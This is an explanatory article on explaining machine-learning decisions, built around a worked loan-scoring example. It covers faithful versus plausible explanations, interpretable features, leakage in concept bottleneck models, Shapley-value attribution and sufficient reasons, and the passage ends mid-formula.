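# Explaining a machine-learning decision as a line of reasoning from its input features

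## What it takes to explain a decision by reasoning

A machine-learning model turns measurements, called features, into a decision. Features might include an applicant's debt, a patient's temperature, or the words of a message. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. The trained model then takes the features of a new case and returns an output, such as a decision to approve or refuse a loan.

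People affected by a machine-learning decision, and people accountable for it, often want to know why a particular case was decided as it was. One kind of answer is a line of reasoning, a sequence of steps from the feature values to the decision in which each step is based on earlier steps or on stated knowledge. Researchers disagree about what such an explanation must contain and whether the machine or the person should do the reasoning.

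### A small loan model

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans, and the result is a simple table of points. The model adds up an applicant's points and approves anyone with 5 or more. One applicant has a long credit history, no steady job, no co-signer and a lot of debt.

| Feature | Points if the applicant has it | This applicant's points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 3 | 0 |
| Low debt | 2 | 0 |
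| Long credit history | 2 | 2 |
| Co-signer | 1 | 0 |
| Total (5 needed) | 8 | 2 |

The bank refuses her. It could explain the refusal by listing her points: 0 for employment, 0 for debt, 2 for credit history and 0 for a co-signer, for a total of 2. The list is accurate and covers the model's whole computation, but it doesn't show which facts mattered, because her three zeros look alike. A steady job alone would have raised her total to 5 and got her approved. Low debt alone would have raised it to 4 and a co-signer alone to 3, so without a steady job she would have needed both. She can work this out from the table by trying the combinations of the three missing features. There are only eight, counting her present position, but with forty missing features there would be about a trillion.

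Lawmakers and judges have faced the same problem. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires lenders to give specific principal reasons for a refusal, and telling an applicant that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation either. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell a customer how far different data would have changed the result, as the sentence about the steady job would do for the loan applicant.

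### Faithful and plausible explanations

If the bank gives her an explanation instead of the sum, it can be convincing without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on programs that process language, describe this distinction with two terms from earlier research. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

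If the bank wrote that she had not lived long enough at her address, many readers would accept the explanation because it sounds like something lenders care about, but it would be false because this model has no such feature. "Your debts are too high" is harder to judge. The model does use debt, and she missed 2 points on it, but clearing the debt would have raised her score only to 4, and she still would not have got the loan. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, which will make it wrong for some inputs.

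They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people's ratings of explanations measure plausibility, not faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This argument is too strong for a model with four features, where anyone can check a sentence against the table, but it is a fair warning about models with millions of internal numbers.

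Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility as a separate quality, meaning whether the explanation helps the reader achieve her goal. The address story also does badly on utility, because the applicant might stay at the same address for two years, apply again and get the same 2 points.

### Four kinds of system

The demand for a line of reasoning comes from Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), in *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, a position paper that offers distinctions and an argument and does not test any explanations. Its starting point was a muddle over words. The three researchers counted terms such as "explain" and "interpret" in ten years of conference proceedings on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and cognitive science, and looked at the words around them. Some researchers used the terms for probing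 how a system works. Others used them for relating an output to a particular input. Doran and colleagues built that difference into a typology:

- An *opaque* system gives the user an output and no sign of how the input led to it. The model may be a trade secret, or so complicated that inspecting the code doesn't help. The applicant sees the word "refused".
- An *interpretable* system lets the user see, study and understand how the mathematics carries inputs to outputs. A regression model qualifies because a user can compare its weights, and so does the loan model once the bank publishes its table. Doran and colleagues doubt that most users could interpret a deep neural network in this sense.
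- A *comprehensible* system emits symbols along with its output, usually words or pictures, which the user can relate to the input. Its workings can stay hidden. A bank that kept its table secret and printed "employment, debt" under the refusal would be running one. The user has to make sense of the symbols from her own knowledge, so comprehensibility comes in degrees.
- A *truly explainable* system constructs the line of reasoning itself and delivers a finished explanation, with no person needed to complete it.

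The case for truly explainable systems is that published tables and printed labels leave part of a decision unexplained. Doran and colleagues argue that the kind of rules a learning algorithm extracts from data show how a model decides, but not why. The loan table, for example, gives employment 3 points, but nothing in it connects having a job with repaying a loan. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, trace this doubt to 1983, when the researcher William Clancey questioned whether the bare if-then rules of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections, were suitable for teaching.

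Labels and pictures have a different shortcoming because somebody has to interpret them. The same can be true of American notices refusing credit. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must accurately describe factors it actually scored, but need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Age of automobile" is acceptable even if the applicant can't see how it bears on her creditworthiness. Such a notice can be faithful and still leave her to supply all the reasoning.

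Doran and colleagues conclude that interpretable and comprehensible models "enable explanations of decisions, but do not yield explanations themselves". They consider it dangerous to leave the explaining to analysts who examine a model or its outputs, because analysts with different background knowledge (facts and rules about the domain that are not in the model) may deduce different explanations. For example, one analyst might read the label "employment" as a lack of income, and another as a sign of an unsettled life. Their advice would then differ, since a pension would solve only the first problem. Doran and colleagues gave no data in their 2017 paper on how often this happens, but others have since gathered some.

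### A reasoning engine and a knowledge base

Their remedy is to attach a reasoning engine to a comprehensible model. The engine combines the symbols that the model emits with a knowledge base, which stores facts about the domain and how the concepts behind the symbols relate. It then deduces how the symbols bear on the decision. In the loan case, the model might emit "no steady job", and the knowledge base might include the facts that a steady job provides a regular income and that borrowers pay their instalments out of income. The engine would then derive that this applicant has no assured means of paying, and would output that as the reason for refusing her. Every analyst would receive the same chain of reasoning. Doran and colleagues only sketched such an engine in a diagram, but working ones now exist.

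The chain of reasoning in the sketch may be unfaithful even if each step about income and instalments is correct, because the loan model contains nothing about income or instalments. Training gave employment 3 points because of whatever patterns the past loans contained. The engine has derived why a refusal would be sensible, but nobody has yet shown that this is why the model refused. The problem is worse when the symbols come from a system whose workings are hidden. Building the symbolic reasoning into the model only partly helps. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that explanations drawn from an explicit symbolic component are faithful to that component but do not account for how the neural network produced the symbols.

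Doran and colleagues think an explanation need not give every audience the full chain of reasoning, and that completeness may not even be desirable. They compare a machine to a doctor. With a patient, the doctor acts like a comprehensible system, explaining the diagnosis through a few high-level indicators from the tests. With colleagues, she acts like an interpretable system, sketching a technical route from symptoms and results to diagnosis that they can check. She may also leave things out on purpose, to work with the patient's imperfect preconceptions or to spare him frightening details that make no difference to the treatment.

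The example is persuasive, but it also reveals a problem with the remedy. The doctor decides what to omit by considering the patient in front of her, whereas an engine that reasons only from symbols and a store of domain facts has no information about the patient. Within a year, Besold, one of the three authors, had partly taken the listener into account in work with Uckelman. They hold that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the person act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. They write that the algorithm's "no" may be a reason why a bank denied a loan, but that it explains about as much as "because I said so" explains to a child. They infer that no single answer can be guaranteed to explain a decision to everybody.

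### Reasoning by the reader

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process in which a person reasons over transparent information about a model, interprets it using background knowledge, and arrives at understanding. By this definition, a transparent system's output explains nothing unless the person reaches that understanding, however good the output looks.

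Sokol and Flach illustrate this with decision trees, flowcharts in which each answer leads to a further question until a branch ends in a decision. A small tree is explainable to a reader who knows how to follow the branches and what the features mean. A very large tree is equally transparent, but hardly anyone can reason their way through it. For a tree that large, they say, an algorithm should take over the reasoning, for instance by finding a similar case on a neighbouring branch that ended in the opposite decision. Sokol and Flach are therefore less opposed to Doran and colleagues than their title suggests, since they allow either the person or the algorithm to do the reasoning. But they reject the idea that a decision is explained once the machine has printed an argument.

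Sokol and Flach also do not accept that someone who can carry out a model's calculation understands it. A student can memorise the answers to an exam and still fail on a slightly different question. Similarly, the loan applicant can add 0, 0, 2 and 0, but she understands her refusal only if she can say whether a co-signer would have been enough. Transparent displays can even mislead. In a study they cite, people without technical training looked at a decision tree and assumed that the feature in its top question was the most important one.

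More recent work takes a similar view. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that contributes to a particular kind of person's understanding of something in a given context, and treats explaining as a two-way exchange that continues until the need is met. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) distinguishes the analyst's interpretation of the evidence about a model from the recipient's interpretation of the analyst's account, each made under its own set of assumptions. Even if a reasoning engine could give everyone the same text, rather than accounts that vary by analyst, two people might still interpret it differently.

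### What each view asks of a machine

Doran and colleagues argue that a machine needs explicit knowledge of its domain and the ability to carry an inference through to the end, in terms that a person recognises. Someone can assess the result without an audience by checking whether the premises are true and the steps follow. Sokol and Flach argue that a machine needs to give truthful information about the model in terms the particular reader knows, shorten it when there is too much, and respond when the reader asks for more. This requires some knowledge of the reader, which Sokol and Flach admit is hard to obtain, and the only way to find out whether the explanation has worked is to test the reader's understanding.

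The applicant could use both. The machine should try the combinations, since no person could do that for a large model. Only the applicant knows whether she could get a job or a co-signer, so she must be able to ask about either. But neither definition by itself ensures that an explanation is faithful to the model. An engine can reason validly from facts that played no part in the decision, and a careful reader can reason validly from a misleading summary and form a clear but false understanding of the model.

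Explaining her refusal then takes several choices, roughly in this order. The analyst first chooses the terms. "Steady job" is a phrase she knows, but many models use features that nobody has a word for. The analyst next selects the features that account for the refusal. The CFPB commentary allows a lender to compare her either with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants, and the two comparisons can single out different features. The analyst then chooses the steps that connect those features to the decision, with any background knowledge the steps require. The fourth choice is the wording, which a language model (a system trained to produce text) may now write, sometimes to explain its own output. The last choice concerns the reader, who has to follow the explanation and do something with it. Most of these choices have more than one defensible answer, so two competent analysts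 can start from the same table of four features and give her different explanations.

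## Turning input features into terms a person knows

An explanation can't be clearer than its terms. The bank's table was easy to reason about partly because someone had already turned the applicant's records into "steady job" and "low debt". Suppose the model instead stored her debt in a column named x12, rescaled so that the average borrower scores 0. The line of reasoning might then be, "x12 is 1.8, and any value above 0.6 loses 2 points, so she loses 2 points." Each step would be true of the model, and she could check the arithmetic, but she couldn't tell that x12 was her debt.

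An analyst can convert a rescaled column back into euros if she has the formula used to rescale it. A pixel is harder to translate, because the brightness of one dot in a photograph means nothing by itself, and the same dot may fall on a beak in one picture and on the sky in the next. Both kinds of input can be turned into concepts, which are properties that people have a word for. An analyst can define "high debt" with an amount and a cut-off, but detecting a "beak" among thousands of pixels requires a program.

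### What makes a feature usable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) claim in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that "models are only as interpretable as their features". They had built or explained models for experts in five fields. One group of experts screened child abuse reports with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a linear regression, which researchers usually count as an interpretable model, but this one had more than 400 features. When the screeners saw how much each feature had contributed to the score, most of their confusion and distrust came from the features themselves. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE", even though people had chosen the features by hand and written them in English.

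Zytek and colleagues drew up a list of properties that a feature may need, depending on who reads the explanation:

- A *readable* feature uses only words and codes the reader knows, which rules out x12.
- A *human-worded* feature is phrased as the reader would phrase it. The screeners preferred "the child has no siblings" to "the child has siblings: FALSE".
- An *understandable* feature refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about. Age usually qualifies and the logarithm of humidity usually doesn't.
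- A *meaningful* feature is one the reader has reason to connect with the outcome. A screener objected when the model lowered a child's risk because both parents' dates of birth were missing.
- A *trackable* feature leads back to the raw data, and a *simulatable* one comes with enough detail for the reader to recompute it. "Test grade over time" is only trackable, since it could mean a trend or a difference from the average.

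Programmers often make features harder for people to understand when they prepare data for a model. In Zytek and colleagues' forestry example, an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784 after rescaling. Sorting elevations into equal-width bins puts it in "2525m–3192m", whereas an ecologist would call the place subalpine. Models that accept only numbers also need categories split into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible value. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such changes before explaining a model's decision.

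Broader terms can be less useful than the original features, and they can hide important information. Security analysts got more use from the original network logs than from summary features because they had to investigate particular addresses. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that raises a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending if he is black, and a developer who includes race in a concept called "socioeconomic factors". The resulting explanation would be easy to read, but it would hide the most important fact, that the model used race. Similarly, though on a smaller scale, leaving out the missing birth dates would have made the child-welfare explanation more plausible but less faithful.

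### Grouping variables under expert concepts

Large tables often contain many columns that measure nearly the same thing. In *Concept Tree*, Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019) used a database of 134 monthly indicators of the American economy. They trained a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees (here 200), to predict whether unemployment had fallen since the previous month. Because nobody can follow 200 trees, they explained the forest through a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. They started from TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that uses the complex model to label many cases, some of them invented, and grows a single decision tree from the labels.

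In the ordinary TREPAN tree, each question could combine three tests on different variables. Eight of the nine variables in the top three questions concerned the labour market, but readers had to work that out from the names. One branch tested civilian employment and another the number of employees outside farming, although the two series move together so closely that either would have worked. A reader could easily have mistaken this accidental choice for a finding about the economy.

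Renard and colleagues sorted the indicators into the eight groups in the database's documentation, such as housing, prices and the labour market. At each question, the algorithm builds the best test it can from each group separately and keeps the one that best separates the outcomes. Each question then concerns a single concept, and the reader can inspect the individual variables in it. A second version needs no expert because it groups variables whose correlation is at least 0.9, but these groups have no names.

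The usual check on a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. With three tests per question, the tree built on expert concepts agreed with the forest 76% of the time and the ordinary tree 72%. With one test, the figures were 65% and 74%. The results varied too much between runs to favour either tree. The trees disagreed with the forest in roughly a quarter to a third of cases, so even a clear account of a tree would often misdescribe the forest. Renard and colleagues based their claim that concepts made the trees easier to interpret on the judgement of economic experts, and did not test readers.

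### Preferring general terms

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) tested readers in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*. Besold, one of the four researchers, had earlier argued alongside Doran that explanations need a knowledge base. Their method, Trepan Reloaded, adds an ontology to TREPAN. An ontology is a formal hierarchy of concepts, which might state that a loan applicant is a kind of person and that male and female are kinds of gender. The researchers expected people to find general concepts easier than specific ones, so they made the algorithm favour features high in the hierarchy.

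TREPAN normally chooses the feature with the highest information gain, meaning the one whose value most reduces uncertainty about the decision. Trepan Reloaded first calculates how specific each feature is:

specificity = 1 − log(number of concepts at or below the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

It then multiplies the feature's information gain by 1 minus the feature's specificity. In a small example with 13 concepts, only two are at or below "loan applicant" (itself and a formal empty concept), so its specificity is 0.73 and it keeps 27% of its gain. "Entity", at the top, keeps about 96%. A feature missing from the ontology keeps none of its gain and can't appear in the tree.

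For the experiment, Confalonieri and colleagues trained one neural network on loan decisions and another on heart disease. They extracted six decision trees from each, half of them with an ontology. They recruited 63 volunteers from among students, friends and acquaintances, and 47 of the volunteers already had some familiarity with decision trees. The volunteers did not know which trees had used an ontology.

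| Task | Correct, ordinary tree | Correct, ontology tree | Average time, ordinary tree | Average time, ontology tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tree to classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement about which features matter | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Find an action that would change the decision | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

A refused loan applicant would care most about the last task. The advantage in classifying cases and judging statements held after the researchers accounted for the complexity of the trees. Average fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

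These are good results for the trees, but a volunteer's answer counted as correct if it matched the tree, even if the neural network would have disagreed. This matters for one of the loan trees, where the ontology had no entries for credit history or education, so the algorithm ignored both, while gender, a general concept in this ontology, became the first feature it used. An applicant who read this tree would learn nothing about how her credit history affected the decision, even if the network had relied on it. This can happen even when fidelity is high, because a tree can agree with a network in most cases by using features that are correlated with the ones the network uses. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of using general terms from the benefit of leaving out some features.

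### Finding concepts in pictures

The columns of a table at least have names. For a picture, an analyst has to find the concepts before testing whether the model uses them. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, describe a procedure for image classifiers that needs no access to a model's internals, only the ability to submit pictures and read the scores. For a picture that the classifier has labelled "macaw", it works as follows:

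1. A language model that accepts images proposes names for things in the picture, such as eye, beak and feathers. It isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation program marks the pixels that belong to each named thing. OCCAM drops any name that the program can't locate.
3. An image-editing program erases one marked region and fills the gap to match its surroundings.
4. The classifier scores the edited picture. The concept's contribution is the original score for "macaw" minus the new score.
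5. OCCAM repeats this for every concept and many pictures, and stores the results in an ontology that links classes, pictures, concepts and measured contributions. A language model can then query the ontology, for example for the average drop that each concept causes in a class, and write a report.

Trepan Reloaded takes its hierarchy from experts, whereas OCCAM builds its ontology from the classifier's behaviour. OCCAM's report on macaws listed parrot, tropical bird and plumage among the concepts with large effects, and showed that beak and eye had little effect. The result for the beak is informative, because a person might have expected it to matter. But the large effect of "parrot" explains very little, because a macaw is a parrot and erasing that concept removes most of the bird.

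For volleyball pictures, several classifiers depended on hair, and one, SigLIP, depended on "youth". But erasing the region marked "youth" presumably also removes a young player's face, clothes and posture, so the drop in the score doesn't prove that the classifier responded to age.

On one standard network, erasing a concept OCCAM found reduced the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM, an earlier method that needs access to the network's internals. Erasing the most influential concept in each picture reduced confidence by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM. Removing concepts one at a time can miss those that matter only in combination, like the loan applicant's debt and her lack of a co-signer. Looking for a sufficient reason, which is a smallest set of concepts that guarantees the decision, would account for such combinations.

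Russo and colleagues also tested whether the ontology improved the written reports. For five classes of picture, they gave a language model the same evidence either as plain text, as a flat data file or through the ontology. Four other language models and 30 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each report was grounded in a set of images. The average scores over all judges were 4.31 for plain text, 4.23 for the data file and 4.78 for the ontology. The crowd workers' scores were closer together, at 4.55, 4.33 and 4.70.

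Russo and colleagues describe the human ratings as a control on the language models, not a formal user study. The evidence for the ontology is weak, since the test covered five classes and human ratings rose by only 0.15 over plain text. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to ratings also applies, because a judge looking at pictures of macaws can tell whether a report fits the pictures, but not whether it is true of the classifier. The erasing experiments are better evidence of whether a report is true of the classifier.

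### Models that predict through concepts

Engineers can build a model that has to use named concepts, instead of searching a finished model for them. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A neural network turns the input into a score for each concept, and a second, usually simple, model computes the decision from those scores alone. For example, a bank could train a network to read applicants' bank statements and letters and output scores for "steady job", "low debt", "long credit history" and "co-signer". The points table would then turn those scores into a decision.

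This design also lets people correct the model. If the network misses an employment contract, a clerk can set "steady job" to 1 and the table will recalculate the decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a medical example in which a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs. A bottleneck model seems to provide the terms of a line of reasoning, but it often can't guarantee that the decision depends on them, because a concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem researchers call leakage.

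Suppose two applicants both have steady jobs and long credit histories, and earn no other points. The network scores the first applicant 1.0 for "steady job" and the second 0.9, because it learned in training that people in the second applicant's district repay less often. The first applicant gets the loan with 3 + 2 = 5 points, and the second is refused with 2.7 + 2 = 4.7. Both scores round to "has a steady job", so a test of the network's accuracy on that concept would count both as correct. The bank would tell the second applicant that her job score was slightly low, but not that it was low because of where she lives.

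### Measuring leakage

A common measure compares the network's score for a concept with the true value of the concept. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives it as

leakage = max(0, [I(score; decision) − I(true value; decision)] / H(decision))

Here H is the uncertainty about the decision, and I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the score contains more information about the decision than the true value would, the extra information has leaked into the score. A related measure shows whether the scores for two concepts contain more information about each other than the true values do.

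*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a collection of photographs with 158 classes of object but only 40 concepts for their parts. A model given the true concepts could name the right class only about 12% of the time, because many classes share the same parts. Bottleneck models that used decimal scores for the concepts detected them almost perfectly and named the right class between 71% and 75% of the time, close to the 77% of an ordinary network. Most of their success must therefore have come from information that the 40 concept names don't describe.

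The same benchmark tested whether the scores depended on the right part of the picture. Alshami and colleagues used three methods to estimate which pixels had influenced a concept's score. On a dataset with many small parts, all three methods placed less than a tenth of the influence on the named part. The coarseness of the estimates may explain some of this. But in synthetic pictures with one attribute swapped for another, models trained on birds detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models seem to have memorised which attributes go with which species.

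*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another test, which retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the pictures so that the labels become meaningless. A model that predicts through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes. In these leakage tests, a design whose second part reads continuous concept scores leaked strongly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this from a large bottleneck. It proves that even randomly chosen concepts can preserve the information needed to separate the classes if there are roughly as many concepts as numbers in the network's internal description of a picture.

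A model can have a low leakage score and still give an unfaithful explanation. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest leakage scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model. Its score was low because it predicted the class from the image without using its concepts.

### Repairs and their cost

The simplest fix is to round each concept's score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part of the model. The two loan applicants would then both get 5 points. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as a makeshift version of a more general principle, that a concept's internal representation should keep all the information about the concept and nothing else. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that use yes-or-no concepts. Those models were about as accurate as an ordinary network on the bird dataset,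 which has a rich set of concepts, but only 9% or 10% accurate on the photographs with 40 concepts.

*Concept Flow Models* proposes replacing the single bottleneck with a hierarchy of small ones, each using a few concepts to decide part of the classification. With k small bottlenecks, it would take k times as many random concepts to preserve accuracy in the same way, which makes leakage harder but still possible.

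Espinosa Zarlenga argues against trying to eliminate leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model with no concept for scales, for example, can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting this information through while training the model to predict correctly when someone sets all the named concepts to their true values. This makes the model more likely to keep each concept's information where a user can change it.

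In one experiment on birds, a model trained this way had 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model with little leakage, and it responded better to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the low-leakage model, about as many as matched between two training runs of the low-leakage model.

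This is a strong case for leaky models as tools that experts can correct, but a weaker defence of their explanations. Comparing the five largest weights leaves out the combined effect of 500 smaller ones, and the gain of 25 percentage points suggests that this effect is large. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But if a bank used a leaky model, it could give a refused applicant her four concept scores and admit that other information had played a part, and she still wouldn't know whether that information was the reason she was refused.

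## Finding the features that account for a decision

The applicant knows every term in the loan table, so the bank can move on to choosing which of her four facts to mention. An explanation would have to select from the child-welfare model's 400 features, because nobody would read a reason with 400 parts.

Analysts choose the features for an explanation in two main ways. Attribution gives each feature a signed number for how much it moved the output. The other way is to find a sufficient reason, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

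The loan model is small enough to work through both by hand. Its four yes-or-no features allow 16 possible applicants, of whom 7 get the loan. Six of these have a steady job along with low debt, a long credit history, or both. The seventh has no steady job but has the other three features, which add up to exactly 5 points.

### Attribution with Shapley values

SHAP, the best-known attribution tool, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The features take the place of the players, and the analyst has to decide what a group of features "wins". For the loan, let v(S) be the chance of approval when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and every other feature is independently yes or no with equal chance. With no features in S, v is 7/16. With all four in S, v is 0, because the bank refuses her. The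 Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and 4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The second bracket is the change in the chance of approval from adding feature i to S. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change over all 24 orders in which someone could learn the four facts about her. For the steady job, the calculation has eight rows:

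| Facts already known | Chance of approval before | Chance after learning she has no steady job | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/16 | 1/8 | −5/16 | 1/4 |
| Debt | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| Credit history | 5/8 | 1/4 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| Co-signer | 3/8 | 0 | −3/8 | 1/12 |
| Debt, credit history | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/12 |
| Debt, co-signer | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/12 |
| Credit history, co-signer | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/12 |
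| All three | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives −0.39. The same calculation gives −0.10 for debt, −0.06 for the co-signer and +0.11 for credit history. The four values sum to −0.44, which is the fall from a 7 in 16 chance of approval to zero. A different assumption about the unknown features, such as one based on the bank's actual mix of applicants, would change these numbers.

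Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list three axioms that single out this formula among all ways of dividing the total:

- *Symmetry*: two features that always make the same difference get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that never makes a difference gets 0.
- *Additivity*: if someone combines two games by adding their payoffs, each player's scores add up too.

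Symmetry and the dummy axiom are easy to accept. Additivity is more doubtful, and Kumar and colleagues quote two game theorists who called it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity suits models that add up separate contributions, as the loan table does until the last step. An average applicant has 4 points and this one has 2, and the Shapley values for her total are −1.5 for the missing job, −1 for debt, −0.5 for the co-signer and +1 for credit history. But the bank then compares the total with a threshold, so whether a point changes the decision depends on the other points. The missing job accounts for three-quarters of the net fall in her total and nearly nine-tenths of the net fall in her chance of approval.

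### Why a score is not yet a reason

The applicant can tell from the scores that the job mattered most, but not that a job alone would have been enough, or that low debt and a co-signer would have helped only if she had both.

Kumar and colleagues trace this problem to the kind of question people ask when they want an explanation, which is usually why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values explain why the applicant's result was 0 rather than 7/16, but nobody's result is 7/16, since the bank either approves or refuses each applicant. Each row of the table above gives a more sensible contrast. The last row, for instance, compares what happens with and without a job when all her other facts are known. The formula averages that contrast with seven others in which some or all of those facts are unknown.

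They use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton to show what the averaging loses. A beetle grows unusually long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. To explain why this beetle has longer wings than another, people prefer to mention the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary when the other is present. A score that divides the outcome among all three factors hides that difference. In the loan refusal, the missing job plays a similar role to the temperature.

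Attribution scores can also be a poor guide to action. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that scores people by 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0. A person with x = 1 gets the top score of 2, and x gets an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower her score, but the positive attribution might lead her to conclude that raising x would help.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this isn't confined to odd examples. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline average, and linear, meaning that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP is both. They suppose that a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near one case, such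 as "more income helps" and "more income hurts", and sees only the attribution. The user's test has a specificity, the chance of keeping the first description when it is true, and a sensitivity, the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. In the worst case over a rich class of models,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip does as well, with 0.5 for each. The proof uses the fact that SHAP scores depend on how the model treats cases far from the one in question. For example, more income could help people like the applicant in one model and hurt them in another. Income can still get the same score in both if each model's treatment of people with incomes far from the applicant's is changed suitably.

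A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They tested whether attributions showed in which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP came close to random guessing on both tasks. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one case, did better on simple tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and checking the model's output each time. In the loan table, the sign of a score always gives the right direction because every point counts towards approval, but the theorem is a problem for models whose shape the user doesn't know.

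Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make that last condition precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other cases more than the prediction alone does. SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, but become informative once she knows that the tree is shallow. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

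### Facts that guarantee the decision

A sufficient reason supports a definite inference: anyone with these values gets this decision. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define it formally under its other name, abductive explanation. Let v be the applicant, κ the model and X a set of features. X guarantees the decision if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

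A set of features X is a sufficient reason for a decision if it guarantees the decision but no longer does once any one feature is removed. "Smallest" means only that the set has no unnecessary features. Another sufficient reason for the same decision may have fewer features.

An analyst can find one by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn. At every step, a solver, which is a program that finds a case meeting given conditions or proves that there is none, looks for an input that agrees with the applicant on the remaining features but gets a different decision. If no such input exists, the feature can go. If the solver finds one, the feature stays. For the loan refusal:

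1. Drop credit history. With no job, no co-signer and high debt, nobody can get more than 2 points, so the refusal still holds.
2. Drop the co-signer. With no job and high debt, the most anyone can get is 3 points, so this feature can go too.
3. Try to drop debt. Someone without a job could have low debt, a long credit history and a co-signer, and get the loan with 5 points. Debt stays.
4. Try to drop the job. Someone with high debt could have a job and a long credit history, and also reach 5. The job stays.

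The result is {no steady job, high debt}. One pass is enough because a set that guarantees the decision still guarantees it when features are added. A feature that had to stay at step 3 therefore can't become unnecessary after later features are removed.

The order in which the analyst tries to drop features affects the result. If the analyst tries debt before the co-signer, the procedure ends with {no steady job, no co-signer}, because low debt and a long credit history add up to only 4 points. This set and the earlier one are the only two sufficient reasons for the refusal, and both are correct.

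The guarantee is narrow when a feature is a number. If the model used income in euros, a reason containing "income = €20,000" would cover only applicants with exactly that income, unless the analyst widened the value to a range.

### Changes that could alter the decision

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change could alter the decision while all the others keep their values. Marques-Silva and Huang write the condition for a set Y as

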